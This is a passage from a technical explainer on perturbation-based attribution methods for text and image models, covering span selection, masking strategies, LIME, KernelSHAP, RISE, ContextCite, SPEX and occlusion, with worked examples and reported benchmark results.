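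If "not a bad" is a single part, all three methods give it an attribution of 0.3. They no longer conflict because no mask separates "not" from "bad". But grouping also hides how the two words produced the score, just as a single segment around the whole bicycle hid the roles of its parts. Showing both the phrase's effect and the roles of its words requires scores for the phrase and for each word.

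### Finding the spans

A fixed window cuts the text after every k words. Like a square grid, it is easy to reproduce but ignores content. Two-word windows split the example into "not a" and "bad film", which separates "not" from "bad" even though the two words belong together.

Punctuation gives better sentence boundaries. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* splits the text at line breaks and then applies a standard English sentence splitter. Splitting at line breaks first keeps headings and list items, which often lack a full stop, from being merged with the next sentence.

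Text doesn't mark where phrases begin and end, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues find them with a dependency parser, a program that links each word to the word it modifies. The links form a tree, usually with the main verb at the top. Any branch below a maximum length (ten tokens in their experiments) becomes a phrase, and the algorithm divides longer branches in the same way. A second pass rejoins fragments such as "to" and "the store".

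*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses a dependency tree to choose the masks rather than the spans. It scores each word separately but tests it only in certain sets of words. Each set contains all the words above some level of the tree and any selection of words from that level, but none below the level of the word being scored.

In "not a bad film", the other three words depend on "film". To score "not", the method adds it to five sets: the empty set, "film" alone, and "film" with "a", "bad" or both. An exact Shapley value would use all eight subsets of the other words. With the invented scores, the five gains average 0.22 for "not" and −0.08 for "bad", which is at least negative. The attributions add up to 0.14 rather than 0.3 because the method does not satisfy the efficiency axiom.

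The reduction in the number of sets grows with sentence length. For a ten-word sentence with one, three, four and two words on successive levels of the tree, no word needs more than 25 sets, compared with 512 for exact Shapley values. But the number grows exponentially with the width of the widest level, so a flat tree can still require many sets.

Amara and colleagues explained next-word predictions for sentences of 5 to 15 tokens. They kept the half of the words with the highest attributions and measured how far the probabilities of the model's ten most likely next tokens fell. The results below are for a collection of factual statements, and lower values are better.

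| Method | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.711 | 0.572 |
| LIME | 0.689 | 0.590 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.760 | 0.257 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.638 | 0.350 |

SyntaxShap did best on Mistral, but simple removal clearly beat it on GPT-2. The Mistral result is also hard to interpret, because one-at-a-time removal and a sampled version of the Shapley value both did worse than random scores there.

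Amara and colleagues collected 22 sentences in which Mistral's predicted next word ignored a negation, as in "A father is not a father". SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in over 80% of them. They conclude that the model's reasoning differs from people's, but inaccurate attributions could also produce this result. SyntaxShap also handles only one sentence at a time and depends on the parser, which is less accurate outside English.

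### Splitting where words interact least

An earlier method, from the period when most work on text explained classifiers, finds phrases from the model's own behaviour. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, call it HEDGE. It starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits a span in two at the point where the halves interact least. The interaction between spans A and B is

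v(S ∪ {A, B}) − v(S ∪ {A}) − v(S ∪ {B}) + v(S),

averaged over sets S of neighbouring spans, with a padding token in place of the missing words.

The first split of "not a bad film" has no neighbouring spans. Cutting after "not" or after "a" gives an interaction of 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.8. Cutting after "bad" gives 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so HEDGE splits off "film" and keeps "not a bad" together until a later step.

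The method scores each span by giving the model only that span and subtracting the probability of the most likely other class from that of the predicted class. "Not" scores −0.2 and "bad" scores −0.8, but "not a bad" scores +0.6, so the hierarchy shows two negative words combining into a positive phrase.

Chen and colleagues found a real case of this in a positive review containing "not a bad". The language model BERT classified the review correctly, and HEDGE isolated the phrase at the first step. An LSTM, an older type of network, classified the same review as negative. HEDGE found no such interaction in the LSTM, where "bad" pushed the prediction toward negative.

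Deleting the 20% of words that HEDGE scored highest lowered BERT's predicted probability by 0.479 on short film reviews and 0.411 on long ones, compared with 0.464 and 0.335 when words were scored by removing them one at a time. This test used only the single-word scores at the bottom of HEDGE's hierarchy, so it provides little evidence about the phrases.

Chen and colleagues scattered the words of the top-scoring phrase at random through the rest of the text. On short reviews, this lowered BERT's probability by 0.124 and the LSTM's by 0.020, which suggests that BERT relied more on the words being together.

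*PE* (2024), which proposes a faster way to build such hierarchies, argues that HEDGE ignores grammar and interactions between words that aren't next to each other. For example, in "not, whatever the critics wrote, bad", HEDGE can group "not" with "bad" only in a span that also includes "whatever the critics wrote".

### Removing parts of a prompt

Covering one region of an image leaves the others in place, but deleting words from a text moves the words that follow and can change the meaning of what remains. Deleting "bad" from "not a bad film" leaves "not a film", which is grammatical but makes a different claim. Removing a whole sentence usually leaves the grammar intact, although a "She" in the next sentence may no longer refer to anyone. The importance score for the removed sentence then includes the effect of losing that reference as well as the effect of losing the sentence's own content.

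Amara and colleagues remove tokens by setting the attention to them to zero, so the tokens stay in place but the model ignores them. Replacing the tokens with random words gave nearly the same results in their experiments, which covered only short single sentences.

Some parts of a prompt should never be removed. Without the question, a question-answering model has no task, and the change in its output can't be used to judge the evidence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore assign attributions only to the context and exclude template text such as "Context:". The resulting explanation shows which passages mattered given the question, but not how much the question's wording mattered.

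### Scoring a generated answer

A classifier returns a probability for each class, but a chatbot returns text. To compute attributions, the user needs a number that shows how strongly a masked prompt still supports the original answer. Pan and colleagues use the average log-probability of that answer:

v(S) = (1/T) Σ log P(rₜ | Q, S, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁).

Here Q is the question, S is the set of context sentences that remain, and r₁ to r_T are the tokens of the original answer. The model scores the original answer instead of writing a new one. It reads the masked prompt and the original answer, and returns the probability of each answer token given everything before it.

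Suppose an answer has two tokens whose probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 with the full prompt, and 0.2 and 0.5 when one sentence is removed. The average log-probability falls from −0.16 to −1.15, so one-at-a-time removal gives that sentence an attribution of 0.99.

Averaging can dilute an effect on one important word. If a ten-token answer contains a year whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the year's log-probability drops by 4.5, but the average across the answer drops by only 0.45. Earlier answer tokens can also make later ones easier to predict. When an answer repeats a name, the model can predict the second mention from the first, even if the source sentence has been removed. One remedy is to explain only the relevant words of the answer, as *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) does for claims made by AI agents.

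Some commercial models return only text. The user must then generate a new answer for every masked prompt and measure its similarity to the original answer. One option is BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts by their meaning in context. Similarity scores can miss small but important changes, such as the change from "The bridge opened in 1912" to "The bridge opened in 1921".

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several such scores on news summaries. They recommend log-probability where it is available, because its explanations did well under all three evaluation scores. Among the text-only options, BERTScore came closest to log-probability. Yet when they surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners, 62.5% preferred the BERTScore explanations in one comparison, while 29.5% preferred the log-probability ones. As with the ratings of image segments, this preference doesn't show that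 BERTScore was more faithful.

### Coarse-to-fine division

Coarse-to-fine division first finds the important sentences, then looks for the important words inside them. MExGen, the framework from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, uses this approach.

1. Divide the context into sentences and mark the parts that must stay, such as the question.
2. Run the model on the full prompt and save its answer.
3. Mask sentences, score the saved answer for each mask and compute an attribution for every sentence.
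4. Select the most important sentences. In the summarisation experiments, these were up to three sentences whose attributions exceeded a threshold. For questions about short passages, only the top sentence went forward.
5. Split the selected sentences into phrases or words, and leave the others whole.
6. Compute attributions again for this mixture of parts.

For a 1,000-word prompt with 50 sentences of 20 words each, removing one word at a time takes 1,001 model calls, including one for the intact prompt. The first round of MExGen takes 51. If the top three sentences are then split into words, the second round has 47 sentences and 60 words, so it takes 107 more calls, for a total of 158. Saving the first-round results would reduce the total to 111, because removing one of the 47 unsplit sentences produces the same prompt in both rounds.

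MExGen can also use two methods that test combinations of parts. L-SHAP, a local version of the Shapley value, measures the effect of removing a part when up to two others within two positions are also missing. This takes about nine distinct masks per part. C-LIME fits a linear surrogate using ten masks per part, each of which replaces at most three parts.

| Method | Every word | Sentences, then words in the top three |
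|---|---|---|
| One part at a time | 1,001 | 158 |
| L-SHAP | about 9,000 | about 1,400 |
| C-LIME | 10,000 | 1,570 |

Coarse-to-fine division therefore needs about a sixth of the calls with each method. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also used it on three newer language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, applying MExGen with L-SHAP to score sentences first and then the words of the highest-scoring sentence.

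*AttriBoT* (2024) tests paragraphs first, then drops the unimportant ones from the prompt and tests the sentences in the rest, so the later calls also process less text. It assumes that the effect of removing a whole paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one at a time.

That assumption fails when two sentences can substitute for each other, as the bicycle's wheels did. If both give a person's birthplace, the first round would find their paragraph, but the second would score each sentence near zero.

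Information repeated in distant sentences is harder to detect. Suppose the birthplace appears in sentences 3 and 40. One-at-a-time removal misses both, so neither is split. L-SHAP misses them too, because it only masks nearby sentences together. C-LIME can remove both at once, but it rarely does. Even if all 500 of its first-round masks replaced three random sentences, only about one would include both 3 and 40. ContextCite, which tests random subsets of sentences, removes such pairs much more often.

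### What experiments found about span size

In 2026, Tang and colleagues compared splitting text into sentences with splitting it into words, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their system traces a claim in an assistant's answer back to the earlier messages and tool results it came from. They tested 122 claims from 20 conversations, and measured how well the links the system found between messages matched reference links (F1) and what share of the original sources it found (recall). Both scores run from 0 to 1.

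The better unit depended on the attribution method. When the system averaged the model's attention weights, using sentences instead of words raised F1 by 0.16 on one set of conversations and 0.13 on the other. Attention tends to concentrate on punctuation and common words, and averaging over a longer span reduces this effect. For AttnTrace, which runs the model on random subsets of the context, words worked better, raising F1 by 0.07 and recall by 0.28 on one set.

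AttnTrace is the closer comparison for perturbation methods, since it also leaves out parts of the input. Its advantage with words took many runs to achieve, because the number of runs grows with the number of parts, and Tang and colleagues judged it impractical at scale. The sample was also small. Language models produced the reference links, so the scores measure agreement with a plausible account of where each claim came from, which may differ from what the model used.

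Span size can also change which model scores highest. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) tested models that cite their own sources, and did not perturb the input. With single-sentence citations, an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.536, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 0.398 and a 120-billion-parameter GPT model 0.393. With larger citation units, the order reversed, and they scored 0.547, 0.677 and 0.694 respectively. The paper attributes this to larger models drawing on longer stretches of text, which single-sentence citations break up.

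Removal tests must account for length when they compare spans of different sizes. A 20-word sentence with an attribution of 0.4 has a higher score than a 4-word phrase with 0.2, but the phrase contributes more per word. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rank parts by attribution per token and plot the damage against the share of tokens removed.

They compared MExGen on this test with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text, which groups tokens without using grammar. They removed up to 20% of the tokens and measured the area under the curve of the resulting damage, where a larger area is better.

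| Task and model | C-LIME | One part at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short news summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Longer news summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Question answering, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP in every row, but the two methods differ in both their spans and their masks. One-at-a-time removal used MExGen's division into sentences and smaller parts and still did worse than PartitionSHAP on Flan-UL2, so good spans alone were not enough to beat PartitionSHAP. In a separate comparison on DistilBart, standard LIME did worse than C-LIME even with identical spans.

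The surveyed practitioners showed no statistically significant preference between sentence-level explanations and ones that divided the important sentences further.

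## Testing random combinations of parts

Removing one region at a time from the bicycle image fails to show that the wheels matter, because no mask removes both of them. A simple remedy is to create many masks, tossing a coin for each region to decide whether to remove it. About a quarter of these masks remove both wheels, and nobody has to guess in advance which regions can substitute for each other.

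### How RISE makes and uses its masks

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) applies this idea to images without first segmenting them. With the settings in *RISE*, it makes each mask for a 224 by 224 image as follows.

1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid of ones and zeros, where each cell is a one with probability 0.5.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which fills in intermediate values, so the mask fades gradually from 1 to 0 between neighbouring cells.
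3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position, which shifts the grid by up to 32 pixels in each direction.

The method multiplies the image by the mask, runs the model on the result and repeats this N times. The attribution of pixel λ is

S(λ) = [1 / (N × E[M])] × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ),

where f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) is the model's output for the image under mask i, Mᵢ(λ) is the value of that mask at the pixel, and E[M] is the average mask value, here 0.5. A mask that leaves the output high therefore adds a lot to every pixel it keeps, and a mask that destroys the prediction adds little.

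Choosing at random whether to mask each pixel separately would give 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ possible masks, and scattered changes to single pixels can alter a classifier's output in ways unrelated to the image's content. The coarse grid avoids both problems. Smoothing keeps hard edges out of the masked images, and the random shift moves the cell boundaries from one mask to the next, so the heatmap can show detail smaller than a cell.

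For example, a standard network, ResNet-50, mistakenly identified a cow in a photograph of several sheep. RISE's heatmap highlighted the one black sheep as the evidence for "cow". The paper suggests that the training data may have included few black sheep.

### The bicycle under random masks

Applied to the four regions of the bicycle image, with no smoothing or shifting, random masks with a keep-probability of 0.5 give these averages.

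| Region | Average score when kept | Average score when removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wheel) | 0.55 | 0.375 | 0.175 |
| B (wheel) | 0.55 | 0.375 | 0.175 |
| C (frame) | 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.575 |
| D (wall) | 0.4625 | 0.4625 | 0 |

The wheels now rank above the wall. RISE uses the first column, so the wall gets 0.4625 even though it has no effect on the model. A RISE score is therefore meaningful only when compared with other scores for the same image. Subtracting the second column gives the wall the correct score of zero.

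These are averages over all possible masks, but a real run uses only a sample of them. When a mask keeps A, the score is 0.2 or 0.9 depending on the frame, so its standard deviation is 0.35. In a run of 50 masks, about 25 keep A, and the standard error of A's average is 0.35/√25 = 0.07. The gap between A and D is only 0.0875, so the wall would outrank the wheel in roughly one run in ten. With 4,000 masks, the standard error falls to 0.008 and the ranking is reliable.

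RISE's formula is noisier than this because it divides by the expected number of masks that keep a pixel instead of the actual number. If 28 of the 50 masks keep A, its score is 12% too high from this alone. This raises the standard error of A's score to 0.10.

Random masks also work poorly when a prediction depends on many regions being visible at once. If the model recognises an object only when ten particular regions are visible, a keep-probability of 0.5 shows all ten in one mask in 1,024, or about four masks in 4,000. A higher keep-probability would help, but it makes redundancy harder to detect, because at 0.9 only 1% of masks remove both wheels.

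*RISE* compares the method with three others on the ImageNet validation images, using 8,000 masks for ResNet-50 and 4,000 for VGG-16, an older network. One of these others is a sliding window that covers a square of 64 by 64 pixels and moves 8 pixels at a time. Another is Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that requires access to the network's internals.

| Method | ResNet-50 deletion (lower is better) | ResNet-50 insertion (higher is better) | VGG-16 deletion | VGG-16 insertion |
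|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE did best on both scores and both networks, but it needed much more computation. It used thousands of masks, while LIME used 1,000 and the sliding window has 441 positions on such an image. The paper attributes LIME's lower scores to its superpixels, although its smaller number of masks could also explain them. Even with thousands of masks, some of RISE's heatmaps contained patches of background noise, especially for objects of varying size.

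### LIME's weighted fit

LIME also tests random combinations, but it fits a linear surrogate to the results instead of averaging them (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*).

1. Pick at random how many parts to keep, then pick that many parts at random.
2. Run the model on the masked input and record the output.
3. Give the mask a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the intact input and σ is a width that the user sets.
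4. After N masks, use Lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, to select K parts.
5. Fit a weighted linear model to those K parts by least squares. Its coefficients are the attributions.

The first step spreads the masks evenly over all sizes. With coin flips, about 95% of masks for a 49-region image would instead keep between 18 and 31 regions. The weights in the third step favour masks that remove little, because LIME is meant to describe the model close to the input being explained.

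The width σ strongly affects the result. Suppose D² is the number of regions a mask removes, and we fit a linear model to all 16 masks of the bicycle image. Different weightings then give these attributions.

| Weighting | Each wheel | Frame | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All masks equal | 0.175 | 0.575 | 0 |
| LIME, σ² = 2 | 0.155 | 0.629 | 0 |
| LIME, σ² = 0.5 | 0.064 | 0.693 | 0 |
| One region removed at a time | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

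As the kernel width σ shrinks, masks that remove both wheels lose their influence, and LIME approaches one-at-a-time removal. With a narrow width, a user may run the model on thousands of random combinations, but LIME will give nearly all the weight to the few that remove one region. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between attribution methods to choices of this kind. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks that found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

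The linear model can't represent interactions. On the bicycle with equal weights, it accounts for 83% of the variation in the score, and the rest comes from combinations such as a wheel together with the frame. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the user can measure this fit on the sampled masks and report it with the explanation. They also note that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of masks will reveal the reason, because every superpixel has the same tint.

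LIME can uncover serious faults within those limits. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of new posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

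### KernelSHAP's weighting

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, asked which weights would make LIME's linear fit return Shapley values. They proved that a mask that keeps s of n parts must have the weight

(n − 1) / [ (n choose s) × s × (n − s) ],

with no penalty on the coefficients. The resulting method is KernelSHAP. For the four regions, the weight is 0.25 for masks that keep one or three regions and 0.125 for masks that keep two. The empty and full masks get infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both. That is why the attributions add up to the difference between those two outputs. Fitted to all 16 masks, KernelSHAP reproduces the Shapley values of the four regions exactly.

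KernelSHAP weights nearly full and nearly empty masks most heavily, while LIME does so only for nearly full ones. On a 49-region image, just 98 masks keep or remove exactly one region, but they carry about 23% of KernelSHAP's total weight, excluding the empty and full masks.

The difference matters most when features interact. According to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), replacing LIME's weights with Shapley weights significantly changes how non-linear effects are divided among the features. Lundberg and Lee illustrate this with an invented sickness score, which is 5 for a fever alone or a cough alone, 2 for both, and 0 for neither. For a patient with both symptoms, removing either one raises the score by 3, so one-at-a-time removal gives each symptom −3. The Shapley values are 1 and 1, which add up to the patient's score of 2.

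When 30 people were asked to divide the credit, their answers agreed much more closely with the Shapley values than with LIME's. This supports the Shapley value as an intuitive way to share credit, but it doesn't show that a sampled estimate for a large image will be accurate.

One can apply the Shapley weights by drawing masks in proportion to their weights, or by drawing masks with coin flips and applying the weights in the fit. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that both methods have the same target. Their results can differ greatly when few masks are drawn, because coin flips on 49 regions almost never produce the nearly full and nearly empty masks that have the largest weights.

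The SHAP software library combines a fixed list of masks with random draws. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2024) describes how it chooses 100 masks for an input with ten features. The library first includes all 20 masks that keep one or nine features. It would include every mask that keeps two or eight only if the budget were at least 268 masks, so it draws the other 80 at random from those that keep two to eight features. When it draws a mask, it usually adds the opposite mask, which keeps exactly the features that the first one removes. Such pairs make the estimates less variable.

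By the same rule, a 49-region image needs about 430 masks before the library is guaranteed to test every region on its own, and more than 15,000 before it is guaranteed to test every pair.

Olsen and Jullum also found avoidable noise in the usual weighting of masks, where a mask drawn three times counts three times as much as one drawn once, although both need only one model call. They replaced these random counts with each mask's expected weight, given that it was drawn at least once. In simulations with known Shapley values, the new weights and consistent pairing matched the library's accuracy with 5% to 50% fewer evaluations. Their experiments used tabular data, so the reduction could differ for images and text.

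### Which choices affect the score

The methods compared so far differ in several ways at once. RISE and LIME, for instance, use different regions, numbers of masks and formulas. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) separated these choices and tested over 300 combinations of them. The study is also known as *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations*.

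The experiment tested explanations of the top predictions of three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) on 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, and took close to a billion model calls. Each image was divided into up to 49 regions, using either a 7 by 7 grid or SLIC superpixels, and perturbed regions were replaced with the average colour of the training images. The score was the symmetric relevance gain, insertion minus deletion, in percent.

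The table shows the average results for three attribution formulas. "Extremes first" begins with the full and empty masks and then uses all masks that remove or keep one region, then two, and so on until the budget runs out. The largest budget was 4,000 masks for AlexNet and VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

| Masks | Number | RISE formula | LIME formula | SHAP formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region removed | up to 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
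| All but one region removed | up to 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Random | 50 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Random | 400 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 |
| Random | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 |
| Extremes first | 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Extremes first | 400 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 17.3 |
| Extremes first | 4,000 or 8,000 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 18.8 |

The choice of masks made the largest difference. With 50 model calls each, averaging over random combinations scored 16.0 and removing one region at a time scored 13.3. Increasing the number of random masks from 50 to 400 raised the score of RISE's formula by 6.9 points, while a further tenfold or twentyfold increase raised it by only 2.7. Someone with limited compute could therefore get most of the benefit from a few hundred masks.

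The score probably fell to 6.8 because the linear model had as many unknowns as there were masks. With 49 regions, it has 49 weights and an intercept, so it can pass through all 50 points exactly. The effects of interactions between regions then end up in the weights of single regions. An exact fit also stays the same however heavily each point is weighted, which would explain why LIME and SHAP received the same score. Pihlgren and Främling used ordinary least squares without LIME's selection of K parts, so their result is a warning about unrestricted fits with few masks, but it doesn't show that every version of LIME would fail with 50 masks.

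The poor results for "extremes first" show that testing only extreme masks works badly, but they aren't a fair test of the SHAP library. Pihlgren and Främling designed this order to resemble KernelSHAP's default, and were surprised that random masks did better even with the SHAP formula. But with 49 regions, the first 8,000 masks in this order all remove or keep at most three regions. According to Olsen and Jullum, the library would test the 98 most extreme masks and then draw thousands at random from all the other sizes.

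Division and pixel scoring had smaller effects than the masks, but together they mattered more than the formula. These averages cover all the sampling methods, so they are lower than the best scores above.

| Regions and attribution | Prediction difference | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, one score per region | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid, one score per pixel | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
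| SLIC, one score per region | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC, one score per pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

"Prediction difference" subtracts the average output without a region from the original output. To score individual pixels, Pihlgren and Främling gave each pixel an average of the nearby regions' attributions, weighted according to how strongly each region's smooth mask had faded that pixel. With one score per region, the four formulas differed by at most 1.2 points on the grid, while switching from the grid to SLIC added 2.2 to 2.9. With one score per pixel, the formulas differed by up to 1.3 points on the grid, and switching to SLIC added 1.0 to 1.6. Scoring pixels instead of regions added about 2 points on the grid and less than 1 on SLIC.

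Some of the gain from scoring pixels may come from the test itself. When a whole region has one score, its pixels are tied, and the test removes them in an arbitrary order. Pixel scores break the ties, so the test removes the centre of an important region first.

These results make *RISE*'s explanation for its lead over LIME less convincing. With the same random masks and a large budget, the two formulas scored almost the same, and superpixels did better than the grid. RISE's extra masks and smooth pixel scores are more likely reasons.

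All three networks are convolutional networks from 2012 to 2015, so the pattern may not hold for newer architectures. The experiments also left out RISE's random shift, because it doesn't work with the other formulas. The study relies on one removal score, and removed parts are filled with a solid colour both when making the explanation and when testing it. Pihlgren and Främling note that nobody knows whether explanations that do better on this score are more useful to people.

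### Getting more from each mask

If there is enough compute for a few hundred masks but not thousands, a different calculation may extract more information from them. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) keeps the coin-flip masks on a grid of image patches but replaces the average with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence.

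The calculation compares pairs of masks. Some pairs agree about a region, in that both keep it or both remove it, and other pairs disagree. If the region matters, the model's outputs should be more alike when the masks agree. With coin-flip masks and the settings in the paper, the attribution is

HSIC = ¼ × (average similarity of outputs when masks agree − average similarity when they disagree),

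where similarity is 1 for identical outputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. On the bicycle, with the usual similarity function and the median output as its width, the frame scores 0.14, each wheel 0.013 and the wall 0. The order is right, but the frame's score is about eleven times a wheel's, compared with four times under the Shapley value. HSIC is also never negative, so it can't distinguish a region that supports the prediction from one that opposes it.

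HSIC needs fewer model calls than Sobol attribution, an earlier method based on the variance of the output. Sobol attribution builds extra masks for each patch, so it needs p × (d + 2) calls for d patches and a sample of size p, while HSIC needs p. With 49 patches, Sobol attribution needs 51 times as many calls as HSIC for the same sample size. Novello and colleagues report that HSIC was up to 8 times faster than the best previous black-box methods and equally faithful on ImageNet.

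The method can also use the same masks to measure interactions between two patches, without further model calls. It computes the dependence for the pair and subtracts the dependence for each patch alone. A small sample will estimate these interactions less reliably than the scores for single patches. In one of the paper's examples, a puma's whiskers matter only in combination with other areas of the image.

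*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) traces a language model's answer to the context the model received. It needs fewer calls to the model because it assumes that only a few sentences matter.

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Remove a random half of them on average, with every subset equally likely, and repeat this for each mask.
3. Record the probability P that the model gives to its original answer under each mask.
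4. Convert the probability to log(P / (1 − P)).
5. Fit a linear model with Lasso, and use its weights as the attributions.

Without the conversion in step 4, a part's effect can look small just because P is close to 0 or 1. If removing one sentence lowers P from 0.99 to 0.9, and removing another then lowers it to 0.5, the probability falls by 0.09 and then by 0.4. On the converted scale, the falls are 2.4 and 2.2, so a linear model can treat the two sentences as about equally important.

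An ordinary fit to 98 sentences needs at least 99 masks, but Lasso can identify the sentences that matter with far fewer if the answer depends on only a few of them. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 masks for a context of 98 sentences, whereas removing one sentence at a time would have taken 98. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

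They also checked the assumption on news summaries and question answering, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the answer by at least a factor of two. Few sentences were relevant, even in long contexts, and Lasso needed fewer model calls than an ordinary linear fit to predict the effects of new masks accurately.

Random removal also handles the birthplace repeated in sentences 3 and 40, because about 8 of 32 masks remove both. When either sentence is enough, a linear fit to all subsets would assign each sentence half of the total effect. Random removal is less effective when an answer needs five sentences together, because only about one mask in 32 keeps them all and a linear model can't represent a sudden fall when any one is missing.

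Finding such combinations directly requires scoring sets of parts. With 1,000 parts there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, so checking each one is impractical. *SPEX* (2025), by Kang, Butler and colleagues, assumes that only a few interactions between parts matter, and uses methods from channel coding, the theory of correcting errors in transmitted messages, to find them.

In a simplified case where exactly one of 1,024 sentences matters, designed masks can find it with ten model calls. The sentences are numbered from 0 to 1,023, and each number is written with ten binary digits. The first mask removes every sentence whose first digit is 1, the second removes every sentence whose second digit is 1, and so on. A mask lowers the output only if it removes the sentence that matters, so each result gives one digit of that sentence's number.

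Twenty coin-flip masks would also identify the sentence almost every time, but only after comparing the results with all 1,024 candidates. That is easy when the candidates are single sentences, but impractical when they are millions of sets of sentences. Designed masks are useful mainly because the pattern of outputs can be used to find the important interactions without checking every candidate.

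Unlike HSIC and ContextCite, which use uniform random masks, *SPEX* uses a designed set of masks. It handles inputs with more than 1,000 parts. In tests on sentiment classification and two question-answering datasets, Kang and colleagues report that it significantly outperformed other methods on faithfulness and on recovering known interactions. *ProxySPEX* (2025) is designed to find the same kind of sparse interactions with fewer model calls.

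Kang and colleagues warn that the method can fail if the output depends on many interactions instead of a few. It also chooses all its masks before seeing any output, so it can't use early results to focus later calls on the parts that matter. A list of interactions takes longer to read than a heatmap, because the user has to work out what each combination of words or regions means.

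## Searching image regions systematically

A search uses the result of one mask to decide which to try next, unlike methods that fix all their masks in advance. The oldest systematic method is simpler and covers every part of the image in turn.

### Sliding a patch across the image

Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), tested whether an image classifier identifies the object itself or relies on its surroundings. They covered different portions of the image with a grey square and recorded the classifier's output each time, a method called occlusion. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), the square moves in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom, and the changes in output form a heatmap. Zhou and colleagues later filled the square with random pixel values instead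 of grey.

When the steps are shorter than the square, its positions overlap, so several of them cover the same pixel. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) combines the results as

H = Σ (1 − Mᵢ) × (1 − pᵢ / p),

where p is the output for the intact image, pᵢ is the output under mask i, and 1 − Mᵢ is 1 for covered pixels and 0 for the rest. Each position adds its relative drop to every pixel it covers. If covering the bicycle's frame lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2, each covered pixel gains 1 − 0.2/0.9 = 0.78. Dividing by the sum of H at the end makes the heatmap add up to 1.

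Adding the drops for each pixel gives too little weight to evidence near the edges. A 64-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time has 441 positions on a 224 by 224 image. Of these, 64 cover a pixel in the middle, but only one covers a pixel in the corner. Averaging the drops over the positions that cover each pixel would remove this bias.

The result also depends on the size of the square. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the gradient-based method of that name, shows occlusion maps for the class "tiger cat" with squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide. It describes 35 by 35 as a good trade-off between sharp results and a smooth appearance. That judgement is about appearance, so it doesn't establish which size is most faithful. Covering some areas of the image raised the score for "tiger cat", which the paper says may indicate competing classes.

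In the bicycle image, a square that covers one wheel leaves the score at 0.9 because the other wheel is still visible. A square wide enough to cover both wheels would also cover the frame between them. The score would then fall to 0.1, but the user couldn't tell which part caused the fall. Occlusion only tests combinations of neighbouring pixels, however many positions it tries. Halving the step from 8 pixels to 4 raises the number of positions from 441 to 1,681, but none of the new masks removes both wheels and keeps the frame.

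### Trying sets of regions

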